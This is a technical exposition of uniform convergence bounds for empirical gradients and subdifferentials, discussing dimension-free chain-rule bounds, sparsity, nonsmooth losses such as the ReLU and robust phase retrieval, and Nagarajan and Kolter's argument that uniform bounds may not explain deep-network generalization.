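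Foster and colleagues also give a version in which 𝓡 is computed from the observed sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, E[G] is at most 4𝓡/n plus a term of order log(1/δ)/n. This last term is smaller than the 1/√n that McDiarmid's inequality gives, because the bound is on E[G] rather than G and 𝓡 fluctuates little relative to its mean. In exchange, the factor on 𝓡/n is 4 instead of 2.

### The chain rule

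It remains to bound 𝓡. Write the loss as ℓ(θ; zᵢ) = gᵢ(θ·xᵢ), where gᵢ is a function of one number that may depend on the label. Its gradient is gᵢ′(θ·xᵢ)·xᵢ. Suppose that |gᵢ′| ≤ C₁, |gᵢ″| ≤ C₂ and ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ B. The length of a vector is its largest projection on a unit vector v, so

𝓡 = E sup Σᵢ σᵢ · gᵢ′(θ·xᵢ) · (v·xᵢ), over all θ in the ball and all unit vectors v.

Each term multiplies a number that depends only on θ by a number that depends only on v. The chain rule of Foster and colleagues separates them, using a complexity measure that Maurer introduced in 2016. For a class of functions f with K outputs, the *vector-valued Rademacher complexity* is

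E sup Σᵢ Σₖ σᵢₖ·fₖ(zᵢ),

with a separate random sign for every output of every example. Maurer's contraction inequality concerns functions hᵢ that turn the K outputs into one number. If hᵢ changes by at most Λ times the Euclidean distance between its inputs, then E sup Σᵢ σᵢ·hᵢ(f(zᵢ)) is at most √2·Λ times the vector-valued complexity of the class.

Here the two outputs are B·gᵢ′(θ·xᵢ) and C₁·(v·xᵢ), and hᵢ returns the original product. If we change both factors of a product ab, with |a| ≤ C₁ and |b| ≤ B, the product changes by at most B|a − a′| + C₁|b − b′|. This is at most √2 times the Euclidean distance between the rescaled pairs, so Λ = √2 and

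𝓡 ≤ 2B·E sup Σᵢ σᵢgᵢ′(θ·xᵢ) + 2C₁·E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖.

The supremum over v has turned into the length of a random signed sum of the data. The first term is the complexity of an ordinary class of functions with one output each. By the older one-output contraction inequality, replacing gᵢ′(θ·xᵢ) with C₂·(θ·xᵢ) can only increase it. The supremum of Σᵢ σᵢ(θ·xᵢ) over the ball is r‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖, so both terms reduce to the same quantity. The signs are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms in the squared length cancel on average and

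E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ B√n.

This holds in any dimension, even an infinite one. Putting the pieces together, and writing M = C₁B for the bound on the gradients' length and L = C₂B² for the smoothness constant,

E[G] ≤ 4(M + rL)/√n.

For the logistic classification loss, C₁ is 0.30 and C₂ is 0.15. With r = B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound on G is 0.027 for any p.

However, this bound grows in proportion to rL, while a net bound grows only with the logarithm of rL. In the sine example from the first section, where L grows with the frequency k, this bound becomes useless once kr reaches the order of √n.

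The bound also depends on the structure of the loss, not just on M, L and r. Feldman's construction has M = 1/4, L = 2 and r = 1, so the formula would give 9/√n, which is 0.028 for n = 100,000. But with that n and p = 600,000, G is at least 1/8 with probability above one half. His loss depends on θ through exponentially many products ⟨w, θ⟩, while the derivation above allows only one. The general chain rule covers K products, but its terms usually grow with K.

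The bound also requires the curvature C₂ to be finite. For a loss with a kink, such as a single ReLU unit, Foster and colleagues prove that the bound can depend on p again. *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning* (2018) obtains a rate without p for such models, but the rate is slower, of order n^(−1/4), and uses a weaker notion of closeness.

Foster and colleagues extend the chain rule to Hessians. Their bound for the classification loss keeps a factor √(log p), which comes from bounding the norm of a sum of matrices with random signs.

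### Sample sizes for classification and robust regression

Foster and colleagues combine the bound on G with gradient domination for the classification loss and the robust regression loss ρ(y − θ·x). In the regression loss, ρ and its slope take the place of gᵢ above. They assume a fixed bound on the length of the features and, for regression, on the labels.

With exponent a = 1, reaching excess risk η requires on the order of 1/η² examples. With a = 2, it requires on the order of p/η examples if the features have length at most 1 and vary equally in all directions. The factor p comes from the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, which is about 1/p, not from G.

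Up to constants, the bound is the smaller of 1/η² and p/η, which are equal at η = 1/p. For p = 1,000, these are 10,000 and 100,000 at η = 0.01, and 100 million and 10 million at η = 0.0001. Foster and colleagues note that no method can improve on the smaller one by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm only has to find a parameter in the ball where the empirical gradient is of order 1/√n. Such a parameter always exists, because at θ\* the population gradient is zero and the empirical gradient is at most G.

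Earlier work on this model used specialised algorithms. One of them, GLMtron (Kakade and colleagues, 2011), also needs only 1/η² examples and doesn't require the slope of φ to stay above a positive constant, but it has no guarantee of order p/η.

Because of that requirement, the bound can need many examples. For the logistic function with r = B = 1, the bound with a = 1 guarantees an excess risk of 0.01 from about 120,000 examples for any p. At rB = 10, the much smaller slope raises the constant μ in that bound from 1.3 to 5,500r. Another reviewer asked Foster and colleagues to show r and B explicitly in the main theorems. Foster and colleagues give the full constants in an appendix and note that it may be more realistic to treat rB as fixed.

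### Does p come back through the length of the data?

The reviewer who doubted the log(1/δ) term raised a more serious objection, that Foster and colleagues compare their bound with that of Mei and colleagues even though the two make different assumptions about the data. Mei and colleagues assume that the features are sub-Gaussian in each direction. If the features vary about equally in all p directions, a feature vector has length about √p, so the reviewer asked for a comparison with B = √p.

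In an appendix, Foster and colleagues set B = √p. Their bound is of order B²/√n for fixed r, so it becomes p/√n. They give the bound of Mei and colleagues as τ√(p/n), which also becomes p/√n because they set τ = √p.

But the agreement depends on that value of τ. A vector of length √p can have a τ that large if nearly all its variation is along one direction. Standard Gaussian features, the appendix's example, have τ = 1, so the older bound is of order √(p/n), up to the logarithm, and the norm-based bound is larger by a factor of √p. For p = 100, n = 10,000 and r = 1, setting B = 10 in the formula gives 0.73 for the logistic classification loss, while the typical gap at a fixed θ is at most 0.03.

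The bound is loose because one step bounds |v·x| by B. For a Gaussian x and a fixed v, |v·x| is usually around 1, not √p. *Some compact notations for concentration inequalities and user-friendly results* treats the sub-Gaussian case directly, for losses that depend on θ through θ·x and have bounded curvature, and requires n to be at least a constant multiple of p.

The bound is dimension-free in the sense that, for fixed r and B, it does not depend on the number of parameters p. Whether B can stay fixed as p grows depends on the data.

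A natural measure of that is the *effective rank* of the features, the sum of the eigenvalues of E[xxᵀ] divided by the largest one. If all p eigenvalues are equal, it is p. If the j-th eigenvalue is 1/j², it is less than 1.65 for any p. The expected squared length of x is the sum of the eigenvalues, also known as the trace, so the derivation above gives

E[G] ≤ 4(C₁ + C₂rB)·√(trace/n).

For Gaussian features with covariance eigenvalues 1/j², only about one example in a million has norm above 5. With B = 5, and r = 1 and n = 10,000 as before, the formula gives 0.055 for every p. With 100 equal eigenvalues, it gives 0.73. The bound here depends less on the number of parameters than on how evenly the data's variance is spread across directions.

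### Effective rank without a bound on the length

Real features often have no hard limit on their length. *Dimension-free uniform concentration bound for logistic regression* (Nakakita, 2024) drops the assumption of such a limit for the risk of logistic regression, but not for its gradient. It assumes instead that the features are a linear transformation of a vector whose smooth functions concentrate as they would for a Gaussian.

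The older argument, from Rademacher complexity and McDiarmid's inequality, gives an error of order √(trace · log(1/δ)/n). Nakakita's bound replaces the product of the trace and log(1/δ) with a sum. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, the trace is 1,000 and δ is one in a million, the product is about 13,800 and the sum about 1,014, before constants. As a result, the empirical risk converges uniformly whenever effective rank/n goes to zero, whereas the older bound guarantees this only when (effective rank · log n)/n goes to zero.

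The McDiarmid term in the gradient bound has the same weakness, since M = C₁B and B² is at least the trace. When δ is very small, the McDiarmid term can exceed the main term.

Nakakita (2025), in *Improved generalization bounds for binary linear classification via isoperimetry*, extends the analysis to any loss with a bounded slope, including the hinge loss. For Gaussian features whose covariance has largest eigenvalue 1, random labels and no intercept, the largest difference between population and empirical risk exceeds its expectation by more than C₁r√(2 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. This bound does not depend on p or the trace of the covariance. So if the difference stays large when p grows in proportion to n, the cause is a large expectation, not chance variation in the sample.

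Uniform convergence of the gradient fails for robust regression in that proportional regime. Montanari and Saeed show that, in this setting, the limiting distributions describing any local minimum within a suitable set must solve an explicit system of equations.

### Gradient descent with infinitely many parameters

The norm-based bound applies in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. Kernel methods, which fit linear models to implicit features, are the standard case. Stankewitz, Mücke and Rosasco (2021), in *From inexact optimization to learning via gradient concentration*, use this to analyse gradient descent on convex losses. For B ≥ 1 and n large enough, their version of the bound is

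G ≤ 20B²r(C₁ + C₂)·√(log(4/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The iterates of gradient descent can stay in a ball without projection or a penalty. If the population risk is convex, a sufficiently small step along its exact gradient never increases the distance to θ\*. Sampling error adds at most hG to that distance at each step, where h is the step size and G bounds the error in the gradient. Starting from zero, the distance to θ\* after T steps is therefore at most ‖θ\*‖ + hTG. Since G is of order 1/√n, hT can grow to order √n before this bound doubles.

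This is slightly circular, because G depends on a ball that must already contain the iterates. An induction over the steps resolves it. Stankewitz and colleagues set the ball's radius to the larger of 3‖θ\*‖ and 1, and show that the path stays inside.

With hT of order √n, the excess risk of the average iterate is of order 1/√n, and that of the last iterate is larger only by a factor of log T. Stopping early thus regularizes, as a penalty would. *How many Neurons do we need?* (2023) uses the same kind of uniform bound, for functions with values in a Hilbert space, to study shallow networks trained by gradient descent.

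### Sparsity as the other route

Some feature vectors have many coordinates of similar size and a large effective rank, but only a few of the coordinates matter for the prediction. Let θ\* have at most s non-zero coordinates.

The chain rule also works with other norms. Suppose each coordinate of x is at most B in size and the absolute coordinates of θ add up to at most r. If we measure the gap by its largest coordinate, the signed sum Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ contributes its largest coordinate, which averages at most B√(2n log(2p)). The expected gap is then at most

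4B(C₁ + C₂rB)·√(2 log(2p)/n).

The square root of 2 log(2p) is only 5.4 for p = 1,000,000. From this, Foster and colleagues derive an excess risk of order s·log p/n for sparse θ\*. Their theorem requires r to equal exactly the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of θ\*, which nobody knows in practice.

Mei and colleagues add the penalty α‖θ‖₁ to the empirical risk instead, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coordinates. They keep the Euclidean ball as the parameter set. In that ball ‖θ‖₁ can be as large as r√p, so the formula above would be useless. Their theorem instead controls the gradient error only along the line from θ\* to θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every θ ≠ θ\* in the ball,

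|⟨∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ), θ − θ\*⟩| ≤ q·‖θ − θ\*‖₁, where q = (T + Λτ)·√(C log(np)/n).

Here T bounds every coordinate of the per-example gradient, and C depends on r, τ and δ. The constant Λ comes from the theorem's main structural condition, *generalised gradient linearity*:

⟨∇ℓ(θ; z), θ − θ\*⟩ = g(⟨θ − θ\*, ψ(z)⟩; z).

The vector ψ(z) has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ. The function g is Λ-Lipschitz in its first argument and is zero when that argument is zero. In regression and classification, ψ(z) is the feature vector.

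The condition helps because contraction can then replace g with a linear function. Over all θ with ‖θ − θ\*‖₁ ≤ u, this bounds the signed sum by Λu times the largest coordinate of Σᵢ σᵢψ(zᵢ), which is of order τ√(n log p). Dividing by n and u gives the √(log p/n) in q.

The condition excludes some familiar losses, including the squared loss, where g contains the square of its first argument and so has no finite Λ. For the classification loss, Mei and colleagues require that the features be bounded and that uφ′(u) and uφ″(u) be bounded, as they are for the logistic function. If the features are only sub-Gaussian, the bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

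### Why one direction is enough

The bound says little about the full gradient, whose gap may be of order √(p/n). But a short calculation shows that it is enough to locate every stationary point. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ\*, where θ̂ is a stationary point of the penalised risk inside the ball. Suppose that ⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ\*⟩ ≥ m‖θ − θ\*‖² throughout the ball, for some m > 0. At θ̂ the gradient of R̂ cancels the slope of the penalty, so taking the inner product with Δ gives

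m‖Δ‖² + α(‖Δ_off‖₁ − ‖Δ_on‖₁) ≤ q‖Δ‖₁,

where Δ_on contains the coordinates in which θ\* is non-zero, and Δ_off the rest. With α = 2q, rearranging gives

m‖Δ‖² + q‖Δ_off‖₁ ≤ 3q‖Δ_on‖₁ ≤ 3q√s·‖Δ‖.

So ‖Δ_off‖₁ is at most 3‖Δ_on‖₁, and ‖Δ‖ is at most 3q√s/m. The error is of order √(s·log(np)/n). For s = 100 and p = 1,000,000, s·log p is about 1,400, so a constant multiple of a few thousand examples can be enough where millions would otherwise be needed.

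To show that there is only one local minimum, Mei and colleagues need second derivatives as well. They bound the Hessian error at s-sparse θ and along s-sparse directions by

τ²√(C′s·log(np)/n), provided n ≥ C′s·log(np),

where C′ plays the same role as C. The proof can use a net here, because sparse vectors have small nets. An earlier proof of uniqueness by Loh, for linear regression with certain other penalties, needed n of order s². The s·log² p of Mei and colleagues is smaller once s exceeds log² p.

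*Statistical Inference for High-Dimensional Robust Linear Regression Models via Recursive Online-Score Estimation* (2025) extends the approach to robust regression with an ℓ1 penalty. It assumes that u·ρ′(u) is bounded, as it is for Tukey's loss. Every stationary point then lies within a constant times √(s·log p/n + sα²) of θ\*, and Δ satisfies the same inequality with the factor 3. Any stationary point can therefore serve as the starting estimate for confidence intervals on individual coefficients, so there is no need to find the global minimum of the non-convex risk.

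## Losses that are not smooth

The net proof fails if the loss has a kink, because the gradient can then jump between θ and its net point, however close they are. The functions |θ| and |θ − 0.01| never differ by more than 0.01, but between 0 and 0.01 the first has slope 1 and the second has slope −1, a difference of 2.

The gap can still be small when the loss is not smooth. If the loss is |θ − z|, the derivative of R̂ at θ is the share of examples below θ minus the share above it, so the gap is twice the error in the share below. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds that error at every θ at once, so G is at most √(2 log(2/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, or 0.033 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. This holds on the whole real line and for any distribution of z, and the proof needs no bound on how much a gradient changes with θ. Tian and Royset prove more generally that the slopes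 converge uniformly on the whole line for convex Lipschitz losses of one parameter, if the Lipschitz constant has a finite mean.

### A single ReLU

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(u, 0), is a standard building block of neural networks. Foster and colleagues study the loss max(−y(θ·x), 0), where the label y is 1 or −1 and both x and θ have length at most 1. A correctly classified example contributes no gradient, and a misclassified one contributes −yx. The gradient therefore depends on θ only through which examples it misclassifies. These depend only on the direction of θ, so shrinking the ball of parameters does not improve concentration.

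Their lower bound uses p feature vectors u₁, …, u_p, where uᵢ has a zero in coordinate i and 1/√p in every other coordinate. Each vector appears n/p times in the sample, always with label −1, so each copy of uᵢ contributes the gradient uᵢ if θ·uᵢ ≥ 0 and zero otherwise. The vectors are linearly independent, so for any subset of them, some θ makes exactly the vectors in that subset contribute nonzero gradients.

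Suppose each example gets a random sign. The signs in each group sum to about √(n/p) in absolute value, and the sum is positive for about half the groups. Some θ switches on exactly those groups. Since the uᵢ all point in nearly the same direction, the contributions of those groups add up, and the signed sum has length of order p·√(n/p) = √(pn). The chain rule for Rademacher complexity gave √n for smooth losses of θ·x. Once p exceeds n, the signed sum is of order n, the largest possible.

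The gap itself behaves the same way. Suppose x is equally likely to be any of the p vectors. By chance, some of them appear in the sample more often than expected, and the θ that switches on only those has a gap of about 0.4·√(p/n). For p = 1,000 and n = 100,000 this is about 0.04, compared with about 0.0016 at a θ chosen before the sample is drawn.

The counting argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis shows that G is no larger than this, up to a logarithmic factor. When n ≥ p, varying θ can split n examples into right and wrong in at most (en/p)ᵖ ways. The logarithm of that number is p·log(en/p), which gives a bound on G of order √(p/n) with a logarithmic factor, much as for smooth losses. *Function Gradient Approximation with Random Shallow ReLU Networks with Control Applications* (2024) needs the same change of method. It uses a Lipschitz argument to bound the error in the values of a random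 ReLU network, but needs a VC-dimension argument for the gradient, which is discontinuous. So a kink weakens the bound only slightly when n is well above p, but the bound that does not depend on p no longer holds.

### The soft-margin condition

The *margin* of an example is |θ·x|/(‖θ‖·‖x‖), which is small when the example is nearly on the boundary between the two classes. In the construction above, every example has a margin of only about 1/p under the harmful θ. Foster and colleagues recover a bound that does not depend on p by excluding such parameters.

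Fix an increasing function ω before seeing the data. A parameter θ satisfies the *soft-margin condition* if, for every γ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction ω(γ) of the training examples have margin γ or less. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at every such θ is at most of order

√ω(4γ) + (1/γ)·√(log(1/δ)/n) + 1/(√γ·n^(1/4)),

up to logarithms, for whichever γ makes this smallest.

The proof again counts the ways θ can split the sample. Examples with a small margin can fall on either side, but there are few of them. For the other examples, a dimension of order 1/γ² replaces p in the count.

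For ω(γ) = √γ, the best γ is about n^(−1/3) and the bound is of order n^(−1/12). Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.32 for a million examples and falls to 0.1 only at 10¹². It improves on √(p/n) only when p exceeds n^(5/6). Even if no example had a margin below some fixed level, the formula would give only n^(−1/4). The condition refers to the training sample, so it has the advantage that anyone can check it for a trained model.

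### Comparing graphs instead of slopes

The minima of |θ| and |θ − 0.01| are only 0.01 apart, so comparing slopes at the same θ exaggerates the difference between the functions. Variational analysis, which extends calculus to functions with kinks, offers a comparison that tolerates small shifts in θ.

The *subdifferential* ∂f(θ) is the set of all vectors v such that

f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨v, θ′ − θ⟩ + o(‖θ′ − θ‖) as θ′ → θ,

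where the last term is negligible compared with the distance between the two points. Its members are *subgradients*. Where f is differentiable, the only subgradient is the gradient. At the kink of |θ|, every number from −1 to 1 is one. A point is stationary if its subdifferential contains zero.

The *graph* of the subdifferential is the set of pairs (θ, v) with v in ∂f(θ). For |θ| it is a step with a vertical piece at 0. The graph for |θ − 0.01| is the same step moved by 0.01, so every point on one graph is within 0.01 of a point on the other.

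A function f is *weakly convex* with constant ρ if f(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖² is convex. All convex functions are weakly convex, and so are L-smooth functions, with ρ = L. The composition g(c(θ)) is also weakly convex when g is convex and Lipschitz and c is smooth. The function −|θ| is not, because its slope drops from 1 to −1 at θ = 0, and adding a quadratic does not remove that drop.

The *Moreau envelope* of f is a smoothed version of it:

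f_λ(θ) = min over u of f(u) + ‖u − θ‖²/(2λ).

If λ < 1/ρ, the minimum that defines the envelope is attained at a single point û, and the envelope has gradient (θ − û)/λ. This vector is also a subgradient of f at û, so if the envelope's gradient is small, θ is close to a nearly stationary point of f. For f(θ) = |θ| and λ = 1, the envelope's gradient is θ clipped to [−1, 1]. Shifting f horizontally by 0.01 changes that gradient by at most 0.01.

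In *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy apply this to risks. Suppose each example's loss is weakly convex with constant ρ and changes by at most M times the distance moved in θ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the envelope gradients of R̂ and R with λ = 1/(2ρ) differ by at most a constant times

M·√(p·log(rρn/δ)/n)

everywhere in the ball. The proof uses a net, which works again because û depends continuously on θ: moving θ by ε moves û by at most 2ε. At a fixed θ, û minimises a strongly convex function, so replacing one example moves it by at most 2M/(ρn), and McDiarmid's inequality does the rest.

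The bound carries over to the graphs of the subdifferentials. If θ̂ is a stationary point of R̂, then some point within a distance of order (M/ρ)√(p/n) of θ̂ has a subgradient of R with norm at most of order M√(p/n), up to logarithmic factors. The population gradient at θ̂ itself may still be large.

They also prove a bound that does not depend on p. If R̂ − R varies by at most s, the two graphs are within a distance of order √(s/ρ) of each other. When the loss depends on θ only through θ·x, s is of order 1/√n in any dimension, so the distance is at most of order n^(−1/4). This covers the single ReLU without any margin condition. It does not contradict the lower bound for the ReLU, which compares gradients at the same θ. In that construction, moving θ by about 1/p puts every switched-off example exactly on its kink, and at the new θ, R has a subgradient almost equal to the empirical gradient.

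Davis and Drusvyatskiy left open whether the rate n^(−1/4) can be improved to n^(−1/2). A bound on the gap between the empirical and population risks is not enough to prove the faster rate, because a function can be small and still have a much larger slope. For example, s·sin(θ/√s) stays within s of zero, but its slope reaches √s, which is much larger than s when s is small.

### From one subgradient to the whole set

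For many losses, there is a stronger bound that compares the subdifferentials at the same θ. Ruan (2024), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Subdifferentials in Stochastic Optimization and Learning*, bounds the Hausdorff distance between ∂R̂(θ) and ∂R(θ), which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the other set.

His main theorem bounds the distance between subdifferentials by comparing single subgradients. Suppose two functions are weakly convex on an open set, and one subgradient of each is chosen arbitrarily at every point. If the two chosen subgradients are never more than t apart, then the full subdifferentials are never more than t apart either. This can fail if the subgradients are compared only at a single point. For example, |θ| and 2|θ| both have 0 as a subgradient at θ = 0, but their subdifferentials there, [−1, 1] and [−2, 2], are a distance 1 apart. On an open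 set the comparison includes neighbouring points, where the slopes also differ by 1. The proof uses the fact that a weakly convex function is differentiable almost everywhere, so that its gradient is the only subgradient to choose at those points, and that its subdifferential at a kink is the convex hull of the limits of nearby gradients.

We can therefore pick whichever subgradient is easiest to analyse. Ruan considers losses g(c(θ; z)), where g is a convex function of one number and c is smooth in θ. A kink of g at level k adds a multiple of ∇c(θ; z) to the subgradient if c(θ; z) ≥ k, and nothing otherwise. Chaining handles ∇c, and counting handles the on–off condition. Let d be the VC dimension of the sets {z : c(θ; z) ≥ k}, over all θ and k, and let

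A = (p + d·log n + log(1/δ))/n.

If ∇c has sub-exponential tails, then with probability at least 1 − δ the Hausdorff distance is at most a constant times max(√A, A) throughout the ball. When c is a polynomial in θ of degree K, d is at most of order p·log(Kp), so the rate is √(p/n) up to logarithmic factors, as for smooth losses. The theorem does not require R to be differentiable, and z may be discrete.

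The main application is *robust phase retrieval*, which recovers an unknown vector θ\*, up to its sign, from the squares (x·θ\*)². The loss is |(x·θ)² − (x·θ\*)²|. For Gaussian features and ‖θ\*‖ = 1, earlier work showed that every stationary point of R̂ is within order (p/n)^(1/4) of a stationary point of R. Ruan improves this to order √(p·log p·log n/n), though the logarithms offset much of the gain at moderate sample sizes. For p = 100, ignoring constants, the two expressions are 0.10 and 0.08 with a million examples, and 0.03 and 0.009 with 100 million.

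Without the VC condition, uniform convergence of the gradients can fail. Tian and Royset construct a convex loss in two parameters, max(c(θ; z), 0) + 35‖θ‖², in which c is smooth with a bounded constant and its own gradients converge uniformly. For the full loss, the uniform gap stays at 1/2 or more as n goes to infinity. The boundary between c > 0 and c < 0 oscillates so much that the VC dimension is infinite. The example answers a question about uniform convergence that Shapiro and Xu had left open.

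Weak convexity also rules out downward kinks like that of −|θ|, which deep ReLU networks usually have. *Lipschitzian SLLNs for random functions* (2026) uses a VC framework modelled on Ruan's but is not limited to weakly convex functions.

### What smoothing restores

If the data are spread out, few examples have their kinks near any given θ. Tian and Royset cite the general version, which says that if at each θ the loss is differentiable for almost every example, then R is continuously differentiable and the uniform law holds as n grows.

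The net proof works for the single ReLU if the data are spread out. Let x be uniform on the unit sphere, and take a net of unit vectors θ with spacing ε. Moving from a net point θ₀ to a unit vector within ε of it can switch on or off only the examples in the band |θ₀·x| ≤ ε. The band depends only on θ₀, so Bernstein's inequality and a union bound can limit the number of examples in it at every net point. For p = 100, n = 100,000 and ε = 0.0001, an example falls in a given band with probability 0.0008, and with probability 0.99 no band contains more than about 1.2% of the sample. Moving off the net therefore changes the empirical gradient by at most about 0.012, much less than the 0.14 deviation that the union bound allows at the net points.

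The other option is to smooth the loss by making the slope of max(u, 0) rise linearly from 0 to 1 as u goes from −b/2 to b/2. This changes the loss by at most b/8 and makes it smooth with L = 1/b for features of length 1. The ε-net bound depends on b only through a logarithm, but the bound that doesn't depend on p, 4(M + rL)/√n, becomes 4(1 + 1/b)/√n for r = 1, which is 0.044 for a million examples and b = 0.1.

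These bounds apply to the smoothed loss. The original gradient differs from the smoothed one only on examples within b/2 of the kink, so returning to the original loss changes the empirical and population gradients by at most the share of such examples in the sample and in the population, respectively. Under the soft-margin condition, the gap between the empirical and population gradients is then of order ω(b) + 1/(b√n), up to logarithms. For ω(γ) = √γ and the best b, this is n^(−1/6), or 0.1 for a million examples, ignoring constants, compared with 0.32 from counting splits.

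Results that need second derivatives can fail for nonsmooth losses even when the data have a smooth distribution. In robust phase retrieval with Gaussian features, R is twice differentiable except at ±θ\*, which are its only local minima. Its other stationary points are a maximum at the origin and a sphere of saddle points with radius about 0.44 in the subspace perpendicular to θ\*. By Ruan's bound, the stationary points of R̂ are close to those of R. But Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed p ≥ 4, the probability that R̂ has a spurious local minimum stays above 0.136 as n goes to infinity. The expected number of such minima grows at least as fast as n^(p/2−1).

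The minima in their proof approach the sphere of saddles. At a point where p examples are exactly at their kinks, R̂ can rise linearly in every direction and therefore have a minimum, as in their one-dimensional example. Each example has weight 1/n, so the linear rise outweighs the downward curvature of R only within a distance of order 1/n. Smoothing the loss by a small fixed amount removes the kinks, and Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the smoothed empirical risk has no spurious minima. As *Lipschitzian SLLNs for random functions* points out, such results describe the smoothed problem and do not settle the landscape of the original one.

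## Why the bound says little about very large networks

For a network with a billion parameters, and with r = L = τ = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample-size formula with an even split requires about 21 trillion examples. The sharpest single-net version still requires 2.5 trillion, or 2,500 per parameter. Networks often do well with far fewer. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports that the test error of a two-layer network with about 100 million weights fell roughly as 1/√n when it was trained on 4,096 to 65,536 examples. For a network of that size, the sharpest version of the bound requires 250 billion examples.

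### Where the trillions come from

The bound allows noise of size τ in every direction. With that much noise, it takes 100 billion examples to bring the typical gap at a single fixed θ down to 0.1. If the j-th largest noise variance is 1/j² instead, 165 examples are enough.

However, correcting the noise alone reduces the requirement only from 2.5 trillion to about 1.6 trillion, because the net still has to cover p dimensions.

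The net is so large because it covers the whole ball, though training visits almost none of it. If training took a million steps and we could fix all million parameter vectors before drawing the sample, a union bound over them would need only about 5,000 examples under the uneven noise above. Nearly all of the 1.6 trillion examples are therefore needed because the bound lets the path depend on the data in any way.

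Deep networks can also have an enormous L, because Lipschitz constants multiply from layer to layer. This has a fairly small effect on the net bound. If rL is 10³⁰ instead of 1, the required sample size grows about sevenfold.

The norm-based bound 4(M + rL)/√n is much more sensitive to rL, and r can grow with n. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on the MNIST digits with batches of one example, and the distance of the trained weights from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Two published norm-based bounds on the classification error grew like n^0.68, while the measured test error fell like n^(−0.43). The bounds behaved better with larger batches. For gradients, if r grows like n^0.4 and L stays fixed, the norm-based bound on G falls only like n^(−0.1).

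### An argument against every uniform bound

Shrinking the parameter set to what training can reach may not be enough. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some problems the best possible uniform bound on the error rate is useless even when it covers only the classifiers that the algorithm actually outputs.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input x has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part e with q independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/q. The weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 on each of the n training examples to increase y·f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's output. The weights end at 2nu on the signal coordinates and Σᵢ yᵢeᵢ on the noise coordinates.

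On a new example, y·f(x) is about 4, with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/q). With q = 1,000n the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier gets roughly one new example in 25,000 wrong. The weights contain a copy of each training example's noise eᵢ. On a training example, the inner product of the noise with its copy adds ‖eᵢ‖² ≈ 32, so y·f(x) is about 36.

1. A uniform bound may ignore a set of unlucky samples with total probability δ. It must hold for every pairing of a remaining sample with a classifier trained on a remaining sample.
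2. The classifier trained on a typical sample S has a test error near zero.
3. Flipping the sign of every noise part in S gives a sample S′ with the same distribution as S. On S′, y·f(x) is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier trained on S gets every example of S′ wrong.
4. If δ is at most 1/4, the ignored set contains S with probability at most 1/4 and S′ with probability at most 1/4. At least half of all samples therefore have both S and S′ outside it, and nearly all of those behave as in steps 2 and 3.
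5. The bound must then cover the classifier trained on S together with the sample S′, where the test error is near 0 and the empirical error is 1. It can be no smaller than 1 minus the test error.

The weak point of the argument is step 1, which assumes a two-sided bound. In step 5 the empirical error is far above the test error, which is harmless. The argument therefore does not rule out a guarantee that the test error is not much *higher* than the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this, but they consider it hard to make existing techniques purely one-sided. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern randomised classifiers and are usually stated in one-sided form, also become nearly vacuous here. Their result does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

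Nagarajan and Kolter trained the 100-million-weight network to test whether the effect occurs in ordinary training. Each input is a point in 1,000 dimensions on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.1, and its label is the sphere it lies on. Moving every point in the training set S to the other sphere and flipping its label gives a sample S′ with the same distribution as S. The trained network misclassified all of S′, even with about 65,000 training points, although its test error kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations near the training points.

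### The same example with gradients

Steps 1, 4 and 5 also work with the gradient gap in place of the error rate. Step 3 fails for the linear example because its gradients on S′ are close to the population gradients.

The training loss there is −y·f(x), whose gradient, −yx, does not depend on the weights. The gap is therefore the same at every θ, as in the Gaussian mean example, and its length is about √(32/n), or 0.057 for n = 10,000. The logistic loss multiplies each −yx by a number between 0 and 1 that does depend on the weights. But with q = 1,000n the noise parts are nearly orthogonal, so no choice of those numbers makes the average gradient longer than about 6.2/√n. The population gradient is never longer than 2/√n. So G is at most about 8.2/√n over all weights, however large, and adding noise coordinates does not increase it.

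So the gradients converge uniformly in a problem where the error rate does not, but this convergence is of little use. With the linear loss, the population gradient has length 2/√n, about a third of the gap between the empirical and population gradients at every sample size. To bound a change in risk, we must also multiply the gradient bound by the distance moved, which here is about 6√n. The product is 34, while the actual difference between the average training loss of −36 and the expected loss on a new example of −4 is 32.

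Nagarajan and Kolter report the ReLU network's error on S′ but not its gradient there. If that gradient has length c and the population gradient is close to zero, their argument would show that no uniform bound on the gradient gap can be much smaller than c, even over trained networks alone.

### Replies

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replaces the trained model with a surrogate, a similar model chosen so that uniform convergence holds for it. The difference between test and training risk splits into three parts: the change in population risk from the trained model to the surrogate, the surrogate's own gap, and the change in empirical risk from the surrogate back to the trained model. The ε-net proof uses the same split, with the nearest net point as the surrogate. But here the surrogate need not be close to the trained model in parameter space, so each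 problem needs its own argument for the two changes.

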